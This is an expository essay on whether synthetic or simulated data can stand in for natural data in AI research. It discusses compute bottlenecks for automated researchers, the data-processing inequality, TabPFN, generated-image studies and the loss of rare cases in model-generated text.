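# Whether Simulated or Synthetic Data Can Stand In for the Statistics of Natural Data

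## The claim that a model of the data could replace experiments

Natural data are the text, images and other records that people and the world produce. Synthetic data come from a trained model or a computer program, and they count as simulated when the program follows explicit rules, such as a driving simulator's rules for how cars brake and turn. Engineers use both natural and synthetic data to train neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts using examples. How far synthetic data can replace natural data matters in practice when records are private, expensive or rare. It also matters to an argument about how fast AI research could go once AI systems do most of it.

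The claim concerns the automated researcher, an AI system that does AI research with little or no human help. Some people expect a very capable one to need few experiments because it could work out most results by thinking. One objection is that what a network learns depends on natural data, whose contents nobody can deduce by thought alone. One reply is that the researcher could instead build a model of the data's statistics and get its results from that model.

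Research is already partly automated. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026 and completed 26% of its research and development work under only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. These systems still needed human help on some tasks, and GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve.

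### Why compute may be the limit

AI companies use most of their research compute (processing capacity) to try things out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of this compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The last two are smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that were never released.

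Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he labels a rough research note, sets out the sceptics' argument before arguing against it. They say machine learning is empirical, so nobody knows whether a change works until someone runs it, which takes compute. Past some point, a million brilliant automated researchers would be waiting for the same chips. The sceptics add that ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of experiments yields less progress over time.

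Davidson then gives the economists' version, which uses a standard production formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is a weight, which Davidson sets at 0.5. ρ measures how easily one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to nothing and Y can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4, a value from a study of US manufacturing, the ceiling is about six times today's pace. With ρ = −0.2 it is 32 times. Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research, for which he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would hardly limit progress until labour had grown about a hundred-thousandfold.

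In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at AI companies. It is above 1 when the two inputs replace each other readily, and near 0 when more of one is of little use without more of the other. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips got cheaper relative to salaries. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

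So the answer flips according to whether small experiments count. I would not lean on either figure, 

since Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, which fixes the number of large experiments by assumption. Later work has not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe the evidence on compute as mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model while granting that it could be a strong complement to research labour.

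### Fewer and better experiments

The counter-claim is that better researchers get more out of each chip-hour. Whitfill and Wu's formula for large experiments includes a factor x for how much a company learns about big training runs from small ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant x doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conclusions, but the bottleneck would loosen if x rose as researchers improved.

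Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some reasons to expect this in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He says plentiful compute lets people get by despite bugs and badly chosen settings, so researchers with better intuition and cleaner code would need less of it. He thinks someone could probably have got interesting results in mathematics by training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on its own chains of reasoning, years before anyone made the method work. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted this because many people were working on reasoning in 2022, yet the breakthrough came only with much more compute.

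Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who disagreed about the size of the effect. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each member of staff with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, which would multiply labour by 900. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Some expected large gains from better experimental design. One expected little, because good researchers already choose experiments well and noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another warned that some techniques only work at scale. For example, training on human feedback might do nothing for GPT-2 and still help GPT-3. The sample was tiny and drawn from the interviewers' own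 contacts, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before AI systems did much research.

A reader's comment under the forum copy of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a better case for the counter-claim than any of the survey answers. The reader imagines a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Such a company would surely fall far behind, the reader argues, so why should the gains from better researchers stop at exactly the level people have reached now? Davidson answered that the imagined company would not be short of compute, whereas real researchers keep asking for more, but he also called the reader's argument probably the strongest one against a bottleneck in large experiments.

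His note also gives the most extreme form of the counter-claim, in a toy example he thinks came from Greenblatt. A company with an unlimited supply of AI workers could have them do a network's arithmetic in their heads, and so get the result of any experiment by thought alone. Davidson says this is infeasible in practice and uses it only to show that, in the limit, labour can fully replace compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, according to the figure Greenblatt gives in the interview, so ten million workers doing one operation a second would need roughly a billion years. The workers would also run on chips, which would do far more arithmetic to produce each worker's sum than the sum itself requires.

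The workers in this example simulate the training computation. They would go through every step of the real run on the real training text, and nothing in the example would let them skip a step or do without the text.

### The objection from data, and the reply

*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended), reviews how patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure affects its behaviour on new inputs. If that is right, a researcher who knows everything about the training procedure without knowing anything about the data has only part of what they need to understand the network. Natural data are also full of facts that follow from no principle, such as which words people put together and how often they misspell them.

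The closest thing in print to this reply is a reader's comment by Isaac King, discussed in the newsletter Understanding AI. King argued that the world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics, so one could simulate it and train a network on the results. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* responds that an accurate simulation needs real-world data first. The self-driving company Waymo had driven 20 billion simulated miles by 2021, but it also had 20 million miles on real roads to check the simulator against.

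King was talking about physical tasks, and no published author seems to state the reply in full for AI research. Reconstructed, it takes four premises:

1. What a network learns depends on its training data through their statistics, meaning numbers computed from the data, such as how often one word follows another.
2. An automated researcher can build a model of those statistics.
3. The model has enough fidelity: it matches the natural data closely in the respects that decide the outcome of the experiment.
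4. Getting the outcome from the model takes less compute than the training run it replaces.

Hardly anyone would dispute the dependence on statistics if the word covers everything about the data. The claim becomes useful, and open to doubt, when it means that a short list of numbers is enough. The fidelity premise looks circular. The Understanding AI piece illustrates this with rockets. To build a simulator that catches a design mistake, engineers must already know about that kind of mistake, in which case they could simply avoid it. Similarly, a researcher must know which features of the data matter before being sure of having kept them, and finding that out may be the purpose of the experiment. Still, the newsletter's main complaint, that the real data are missing, has less force for language models, because the company already has the real data.

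### What it means for a model to match the data

In a toy language, every text is a single word. "The" has probability 0.5, "cat" 0.25 and "dog" 0.15, and a thousand rare words have probability 0.0001 each, or 0.1 together. These probabilities are the data distribution.

In a random sample of a hundred texts from the language, about fifty will be "the" and about ten will be rare words, so some 990 rare words will be missing. The rare words are the tail of the distribution. Each one hardly matters, but together they make up a tenth of all texts.

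A generator is any model or program that produces synthetic data. Suppose one generates words from this language, but prints each rare word half as often as it should. It makes up the difference by printing the three common words more often, keeping their relative frequencies the same.

Cross-entropy measures how well such a generator predicts natural texts. It converts the probability q(x) that the generator gives each text x into bits (one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4) and averages over the true distribution p: H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x). On the toy language, a perfect generator scores 2.74 bits, because the language itself is that unpredictable, and the flawed one scores 2.77.

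The 0.03-bit gap is the KL divergence, the extra prediction loss from using one distribution in place of the true one. It is small even though the generator has lost half of its tail.

A learning curve plots test error against the amount of training data. When trained on natural texts, a learner that recognises only the words it has met fails on 9.9% of fresh natural texts after 100 examples, 9.0% after 1,000 and 3.7% after 10,000. When trained on the flawed generator's output, it still fails on 6.1% after 10,000. A good average score therefore does not show that a model is faithful enough, because that depends on which outcome the researcher cares about.

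### Three jobs for a stand-in

People who say that synthetic data could replace natural data may have quite different uses in mind.

The simplest use of synthetic data is to train a network. This is routine in mathematics and coding, where, as Chan and colleagues describe, models generate their own attempts and learn from whether those succeed. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested going further and replacing the original training text with the output of a large organisation of AI workers. Synthetic data may not need to look like natural data for this, but training on it doesn't replace any experiments, because the training run still has to happen.

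Generated data could also serve as a test bed for training methods. A researcher would try two methods on generated data and assume that the one that does better would also do better on natural data. This requires only that the methods rank the same on both kinds of data, which is a weaker requirement than matching natural data in general. But a run of a given size takes the same compute whether its text is natural or generated, so this approach saves compute only if generated data allow smaller or fewer runs.

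The stand-in could instead supply the inputs to a theory. The researcher measures some statistics, puts them into equations and calculates the learning curve without training the network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory that can make such predictions is emerging. If it works, this use could save most of the compute, and the fourth premise looks most plausible here.

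Large AI companies are much shorter of compute than of text. They already hold enormous natural corpora, and a team that wants another million pages for an experiment can fetch them from storage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Greenblatt guesses that the companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel objected that spending shares prove little, since oil is a small part of GDP and the economy would stop without it. That is a fair point about how much data matter, but it doesn't show that a shortage of ordinary text limits experiments. Greenblatt adds that most of the improvement in pre-training data has come from learning how to filter existing data.

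Where real data are scarce, however, a generator that could stand in for the world would be worth having for its samples alone. One of Forethought's interviewees said that real-world data are slow to collect in robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028.

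For text, though, such a model is hard to build cheaply. A language model is a model of the distribution of text, since its basic training lowers its cross-entropy on natural text, and the best ones come from the same training runs that the model was supposed to make unnecessary. A company could spread that cost over many later experiments, but each experiment would still need chips, and the generator would contain no information about the world beyond what came from its training data and its builder's assumptions.

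## What information simulated data can carry

A coin example shows why a fitted generator adds no information about the world to its training data. If a coin lands heads in 60 of 100 flips, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.6. The standard error, roughly how far such an estimate tends to fall from the truth, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049. The coin may still be fair, since a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in about one of every 35 sets of 100 flips.

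The person then writes a program that produces heads with probability 0.6 and runs it a million times. The same formula, applied to the simulated flips, gives a standard error of about 0.0005. Taken at face value, this puts a fair coin 200 standard errors away from the data and rules it out. But the person knows no more about the coin than before, because the simulated flips only give a precise estimate of the 0.6 that the person typed into the program.

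### The data-processing inequality

The general result behind the example is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. It applies to a chain in which each link depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it:

world → real sample → fitted generator → synthetic sample

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A on average. With W for the world, D for the real sample, G for the generator and S for the synthetic sample, the theorem is

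I(W; S) ≤ I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

Anyone who has the real sample could make the synthetic one using only the fitting procedure and some random numbers, neither of which depends on what the world is like. So the synthetic sample cannot contain any information about the world that was missing from the real one.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and S together hold about W splits up in two ways:

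I(W; D) + I(W; S | D) = I(W; S) + I(W; D | S)

I(W; S | D) is the information about W that the synthetic data S adds for someone who already has the real data D. It is zero, so I(W; S) = I(W; D) − I(W; D | S). The subtracted term cannot be negative, and it is the information about W that the generator lost, often about rare cases.

The coin example follows from a similar theorem that Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi prove in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026). They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown number, such as the coin's bias, can be estimated from data. The probability of getting both the real and the simulated flips is a product of two factors, and the factor for the simulated flips contains the 0.6 but not the coin's true bias. A different guess about the true bias therefore changes only the factor for the real flips. Dale and colleagues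 also warn that people who receive synthetic data without the original sample need to know how large that sample was, because a million simulated flips look the same whether the 0.6 came from 100 real flips or from 100 million.

Treating simulated data as real can even make an estimate worse. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) analysed a learner that starts with one real sample, generates a new sample of the same size around its current estimate in every round, and averages all the samples. Because each simulated sample adds its own sampling noise, the variance of the estimate climbs towards π²/6 (about 1.64) times the variance from the real sample alone. If the person with the coin added 100 simulated flips per round, the true error would grow from 0.049 to about 0.063.

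### Where the argument stops

Simulated data can add information if the generator has a source other than the original data. Dale and colleagues give the example of an analyst who knows that a fault in the record drops every second head. Sixty recorded heads then stand for about 120 real ones, and with 40 tails the best estimate of the probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The analyst could encode this by adding 60 simulated heads to the record, which would improve the estimate because they bring in the analyst's knowledge of the fault.

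Li and colleagues turn this into a looser bound. If E is the extra source, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; E | D)

The extra source can be a set of rules, a checker that rejects wrong answers, or another dataset. Random numbers don't count, because they have no connection to the world. The source also has to stay fixed. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, using its own earlier judgements as training data and no outside standard. It accepted fewer answers in every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers stayed the same. They mention this as ongoing work and give no figures, so it is only an illustration.

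The inequality also doesn't account for how easily a learner can use the information. An encrypted text holds as much information as the original for a reader with unlimited computing power, but a neural network trained on it would learn very little. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses this example to explain a measure that Xu, Zhao and colleagues presented in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). The measure counts only the information that a given family of models can extract, so computation such as decryption can increase it.

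Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analysed a classifier that tells two clouds of points apart after estimating the centre of each from a few labelled examples. They showed that, for any finite number of examples, reducing the points to fewer dimensions first makes the classifier more accurate, as long as the reduction keeps the direction that separates the clouds. With 1,000 dimensions, centres four standard deviations apart and ten examples from each cloud, their formula gives an error of about 30%, which falls to about 10% after a reduction to 100 dimensions. A classifier that knew the exact distribution would get 2.3% wrong. Finding the right direction takes further, unlabelled examples, so in practice part of the gain comes from extra data.

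Under the inequality, synthetic data can therefore help a network either by adding information from outside the natural sample or by presenting the sample's information in a form that is easier to learn from. The main question about any particular generator is where its information came from.

### Games and geometry

The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, started from the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned all three only from games against itself. Self-play adds no information to the rules, but it converts them, through computation, into a form that a network can use.

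Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) did something similar for proofs. A program drew random geometric figures, a rule-based engine worked out facts that follow from each figure, and a language model trained on the resulting theorems and proofs. Li and colleagues credit this approach, including later work from 2025, with solving olympiad geometry at the level of a gold medallist. They also cite newer systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms and can use a program to verify what it finds.

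A researcher could study how networks learn chess using only generated games, but predicting human moves requires human games, because the rules of chess contain no information about the people who play. A self-play program can find the winning move in a position without any information about which mistake a tired club player would make there, or which openings were popular in 1972.

### Simulated tables

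Nobody knows the exact rules that generate a table of hospital patients or loan applicants, yet networks trained entirely on synthetic tables now do very well on real ones. TabPFN, a family of such networks now developed by the company Prior Labs, predicts one column of a table from the others, such as whether a borrower will default.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how a program generates the training tables. The program picks a table's size and draws a random graph of variables in which some influence others. It gives random values to the variables that nothing influences, then calculates the rest along the graph using randomly chosen formulas and some noise. The graph and its formulas together are called a structural causal model. The program then selects some variables as the visible columns and one as the target. During training, the network gets some rows with the target filled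 in and predicts it in the others. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN was trained on about 130 million simulated datasets.

The trained network needs no further training for a new real table. It takes in the rows with known answers and predicts the missing answers in a single pass. This approximates Bayesian inference, which here means averaging the predictions of every process the program might have drawn, with more weight on those that fit the known rows. The prior is the set of possible processes and their probabilities.

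The first version of TabPFN handled tables of up to 1,000 rows, and TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, handles up to a million if the table has no more than 200 columns. Its developer, Prior Labs, tested it on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 real datasets. The company reports that TabPFN-3 beat tuned ensembles of gradient-boosted trees, long the standard tool for tables, in about 80% of comparisons. It also reports that TabPFN-3 won 56% of comparisons with AutoGluon, a package that spent four hours combining and tuning many models for each dataset.

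Natural data come in at two points here, although simulation seems to replace them. The known rows of the real table provide nearly all the information about that table. The prior provides only a sense of which relationships are plausible, which its designers got from experience with real tables. Prior Labs added spatial patterns to the program because many real tables contain longitudes and latitudes, and time-ordered tables because real records often accumulate over months or years. The company also improved the handling of rapid oscillations, which the previous version had struggled with.

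In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether the prior had missed anything. They trained the second version of TabPFN a little further on 71 real tables, using a single, fairly old graphics card, and compared it with the original on 29 other real datasets. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, rescaled so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The average rose from 0.954 to 0.976, a large gain for so little extra training on a model that had already been trained on over 100 million simulated tables.

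The gain can't be attributed entirely to the tables being real. Garg and colleagues trained on up to 20,000 rows at a time, compared with about 2,000 for the original model, and found that larger tables gave larger gains. Training on about 97,000 small real tables from web pages made the model worse.

Later results suggest that a better prior can provide some of the benefit of training on real tables. TabPFN-3, trained only on simulated tables, scored 72 points higher on TabArena's chess-style rating than Real-TabPFN-2.5, an earlier model whose name indicates extra training on real data. The network's architecture also changed between the two, so the prior can't explain the whole gain. The field has not settled on one approach. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists TabICL and TabFM among the models trained only on simulated tables,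 while others learn from real ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables.

One could use a much broader prior by training a network on the output of random computer programs, which would give every computable pattern some chance of appearing. Short programs would dominate, so the network would see plenty of repetition, counting and copying, which also occur in text. But if an arbitrary fact takes 100 bits to write down, a random program would produce it at a given place only about once in 2^100 attempts. A network trained this way might well learn faster from natural text afterwards, but it would still need that text to learn facts such as the names of France's rivers.

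### Generated images against real ones

Language models and image generators get their information from natural data, so the inequality applies fully to them. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested its practical consequences in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. Earlier work had found that a vision model trained on generated images could outperform one trained on a much larger collection of real images, which was surprising because the generator had learned from that same collection. Geng and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair because the generated images showed only the kinds of things in the test, while the real images could show anything.

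They therefore compared two ways of getting relevant images. They generated one set by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, for pictures of each category in each test. For the other, they searched LAION-2B, the two billion captioned images used to train the generator, for real pictures of the same categories. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on each set and measured how well it then recognised the categories in five standard tests.

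The largest gain from generated images came on a test of aircraft models. CLIP got 64.9% right without extra training, 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after training on 139,000 retrieved ones. Adding more generated images helped slowly, and matching 15,000 real images took 500,000 generated ones. Generated images did not beat retrieved ones on any of the five tests, and on some they made CLIP worse than it was without extra training. A mixture of generated and retrieved images did worse than retrieved images alone.

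Part of the reason is that the generator got details wrong. For example, many of its images of the Airbus A320, which has one engine on each wing, showed the wrong number of engines or wheels. Geng and colleagues also ran real photographs through the generator, which added its blurs and distortions but preserved their content. Training on these images gave worse results than training on the untouched photographs, but better results than training on fully generated pictures, even when the distortion was fairly strong. So both the visual flaws and the wrong content made the results worse.

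The inequality rules out extra information in the generated images, but it does not predict this result, because the images could still have been easier to learn from. The size of the gap is probably out of date. Geng and colleagues could test only early versions of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern generator had public training data, and image generators have improved a great deal since. Their comparison is still the right test of any claim that generated data beat real data. Generated data have a clearer advantage when the original data are private or lost, or, as Geng and colleagues suggest, when the generator can combine things that never appeared together in its training data.

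### Inferring the world from a few observations

People disagree about whether a powerful enough mind would need very little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known claim that it would in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous researcher who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, quotes this line and argues against it.

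Yudkowsky's claim has some merit, because the laws of physics are short. A program that simulates relativity might take a few thousand bits, while one uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has more than seven million bits. If every bit were relevant, three frames would be more than enough to single out one theory of that length.

Hardly any of those bits have to do with gravity. Three frames give three positions of the apple, which determine a single value for its acceleration, and countless different laws would produce the same value. For a falling apple, relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion at most, while a webcam can locate the apple to perhaps one part in several hundred, so the frames can't favour relativity over Newton's theory. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of relativity, so this doesn't refute him. But an automated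 researcher who wants to skip an experiment needs to know whether a theory is true, and thinking of the theory isn't enough.

The forum post illustrates missing information with a family. If someone says they have three siblings, the first a brother and the second a sister, no amount of intelligence can work out the sex of the third. The author also argues that inference takes time even when the data are sufficient. A map has all the information needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. This comparison is weaker, as the author partly admits, because nobody knows whether finding the laws of physics is similarly hard.

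The author's best argument is about prior knowledge. A mind that derived relativity from three video frames would have to start with very good assumptions about light, space and motion, and it would have to get them from somewhere. TabPFN also depends on prior knowledge. It can make good predictions from a small table in one pass because it was trained on more than 100 million others.

Even if Yudkowsky's claim about physics were right, it would not apply to text. A physical law is short, so a mind that prefers simple explanations might find it from little evidence. The spelling of English words, the names of towns and the things people complain about online have no short description, so to learn them a mind would need at least as many bits of evidence as those facts contain. Simulating the world from its physical laws doesn't avoid this, because the simulation needs a starting state, and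 one detailed enough to produce the right towns and complaints would already contain those facts.

### Which data have a known generating process

People wrote the rules that govern board games, arithmetic, formal proofs and the output of computer programs, so they can generate as much correct data as their compute allows. Experiments on such data need no natural sample. In physical simulation the laws are known, but someone has to measure particulars such as how slippery a wet road is and how pedestrians behave. The process that generates a real table is unknown, and simulation works there because each table comes with rows that help to identify the process.

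Ordinary text has no known generating process. A sentence depends on what its writer knows, wants and remembers, and on what has happened to them recently. A program that generated text from explicit rules would have to model all of this, and nobody can write such a program. The closest substitute is a large language model, but the inequality applies to it because it gets its information from text.

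The limit is less severe for an automated researcher than the coin example suggests, because its company has trillions of words rather than 100 flips. A fitted generator could therefore contain a great deal of information, and one that reached the limit would preserve nearly every statistic an experiment might depend on. But the inequality sets no minimum, so even a program that ignores its training text and prints random letters satisfies it. Only measurement can show how close an actual generator comes to the limit.

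## Rare cases missing from generated samples

Most of what a generator fails to reproduce from its training data is rare. Rare cases drop out because samples are finite, models learn rare things badly, the software that picks each word often discards unlikely ones, and companies train chat models to give the answers people like best. All four causes operate in a single round of generation, and training later models on the output can make the loss worse.

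### Samples of limited size

Suppose one document in a million mentions a particular fact, such as the name of a village's only pub. Each document from a perfect generator omits the fact with probability 0.999999, so a sample of a million documents omits it with probability 0.999999^1,000,000, which is about 1/e, or 37%. If there are 10,000 such facts, about 3,700 will be missing from the sample, about 3,700 will appear once, and about 2,600 will appear at least twice as often as they should.

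Generating more documents makes a sample less likely to miss a rare fact. If a fact appears in one document in a million, a sample of ten million would miss it only about once in 22,000 attempts, but a fact that appears in one document in ten million would still be missed 37% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about unusual behaviour in AI systems. When a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n outputs almost never contains it, so sampling can't show whether its probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

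Natural samples also miss rare cases, but generated samples tend to miss more because they add a second round of sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one in a million natural documents on average, and a researcher fits a generator to a sample of a million documents and it reproduces their frequencies exactly. The fact has a 37% chance of being absent from the natural sample. If it appears there exactly once, it has a 37% chance of being absent from a generated sample of the same size. Across all the possible numbers of appearances in the natural sample, the chance that the generated sample lacks the fact is 53%.

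### Poor fit where examples are few

If a word appears in exactly one of a million documents, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million. A neural network can estimate the rate more precisely by using similar cases. For example, it can guess how often a rare regular plural occurs from how other plurals behave. Similar cases don't help with arbitrary facts, such as the name of a particular pub.

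*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) reports tests of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and of an older type called LSTMs. Both gave too little probability to well-formed sequences, especially rarer ones, and too much to rare ill-formed sequences. Language models have improved a lot since then, but measurements from 2025 still show a shortage of rare words in their output.

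### Why the average loss hides the damage

Training does little to correct these errors, because it lowers the average prediction loss and rare items hardly affect the average. Suppose 10,000 events have a probability of 10^-6 each, so that together they account for 1% of documents. A generator gives each of them only 10^-8 and spreads the remaining probability over everything else in proportion. The KL divergence, or extra prediction loss, is

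0.01 × ln(10^-6 / 10^-8) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats

The generator gives these rare events 99% less probability than it should, but this raises its loss by only 0.036 nats per document (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a language model's loss is around 2 nats per word, its loss on a 500-word document is about 1,000 nats, and the increase is less than 0.004% of that.

A worse generator would also have a low KL divergence. If it lowered each event's probability from 10^-6 to 10^-10, a 99.99% loss, the divergence would be only about 0.08 nats. The divergence becomes infinite only if the generator gives zero probability to an event that can occur.

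Counting these events reveals the problem much more clearly, but only if the researcher has a list of them. A million natural documents would contain about 10,000 of the events, and a million generated ones about 100. Without a list, the researcher can only notice that a particular event is missing, and any given event is missing from 37% of natural samples of this size.

### Decoding rules

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

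P_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

At a temperature of 1, a model samples from the distribution it learned (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026, *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*). Lower temperatures favour tokens that were already likely.

Many systems add a cutoff such as top-p sampling. With p set to 0.9, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps tokens from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and discards the rest.

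Even when a model has perfectly learned the earlier toy language of three common words and a thousand rare ones, these settings remove most or all of the rare words from its samples. A temperature of 0.7 cuts the share of texts with a rare word from one in ten to about one in 300. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes rare words completely, because the probabilities of the three common words already add up to 0.9.

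Real text is less extreme because a word that is rare overall can be likely in context, as "noncoding" is in a genetics paper. But the cutoff applies at every token. If it removed a full tenth of the probability each time, only about 12% of the 20-token passages the model would otherwise write could still appear.

### Preference training

Companies turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model partly by having people compare answers and training the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Suppose 70% of natural answers to a question recommend one book and 30% recommend another, and raters slightly prefer the first. Training pushes the model towards recommending the first book every time, because each answer is rewarded separately and the model gets no reward for keeping the 70/30 split. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its base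 version, which limits this effect.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) cites work by West and Potts (2025) in which base models did well at creative tasks. That fits this account, though other comparisons of base and chat models complicate it.

### Vocabulary and word frequencies

Heaps' law models how vocabulary grows with the length of a text as V = K × n^β, where V is the number of different words among n total words. A smaller β means that vocabulary grows more slowly as the text gets longer. Schaffelder and Gatt had twelve models answer questions from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks with human-written answers. β was 0.618 for the human answers and between 0.531 and 0.576 for the models' answers. Their fitted curves imply that a million words would include about 64,000 different words in the human answers and about 46,000 in those from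 OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Decoding must account for some of this gap, because Schaffelder and Gatt generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The models also wrote about three times as much per answer as people did. Because β changes with corpus length (*Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law*, 2025), values from corpora of different lengths are not strictly comparable.

Bentley and colleagues found a much smaller gap between ChatGPT (0.522) and people (0.539) in HC3, a collection of questions that both answered. In more than 2.7 million abstracts from arXiv, where scientists post papers, they found that signs of AI writing rose sharply from 2023, but vocabulary grew slightly faster than before. Those abstracts mix human and AI writing, and scientists chose what to say in them, so they don't show what a model would write alone.

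In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared eight million words of human text with eight million words of model text. The human texts contained 122,758 different words and the model texts 46,260. In the human corpus, 89% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 69% in the model corpus. Models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and people 870 times.

The models probably don't account for all of the difference in vocabulary. The human texts were selected at random, while the model texts came from a limited set of prompts, which narrows their topics. People also make typing errors, and every new misspelling counts as a new word. When Massaro dropped the words that occurred only once, the gap between the two word-frequency slopes roughly halved. But a researcher trying to reproduce web text would want to keep the misspellings, since they are part of the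 natural data.

Word-frequency slopes come from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls roughly as 1/rank^α, where the most common word has rank 1. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured α separately for the 2,000 most common words and for all the others. They had Llama 3 8B, a small chat model from Meta, rewrite eight collections of human documents without changing the meaning. The collections ranged from forum posts to scientific papers, with about 25,000 to 540,000 documents each. They also used HC3 as a ninth collection.

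For rarer words, α was higher in the model's version of all nine collections, so word frequency fell faster with rank. In a set of forum answers, α rose from 1.65 to 1.85, so a word ten times further down the list was about 71 times less frequent, compared with 45 times in the human original. The model used common words more evenly than people did in eight of the nine collections. Specialised words such as "catalyzes" and emotional ones such as "humiliated" became less frequent.

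In this test, the model had the human document in front of it, rare words included, so it might well have lost more if it had chosen its own topics. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern for rare words at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 and with two other chat models, so low temperature can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that networks learn rare words badly because they see too few examples. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of preference training.

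### Repetition and sameness

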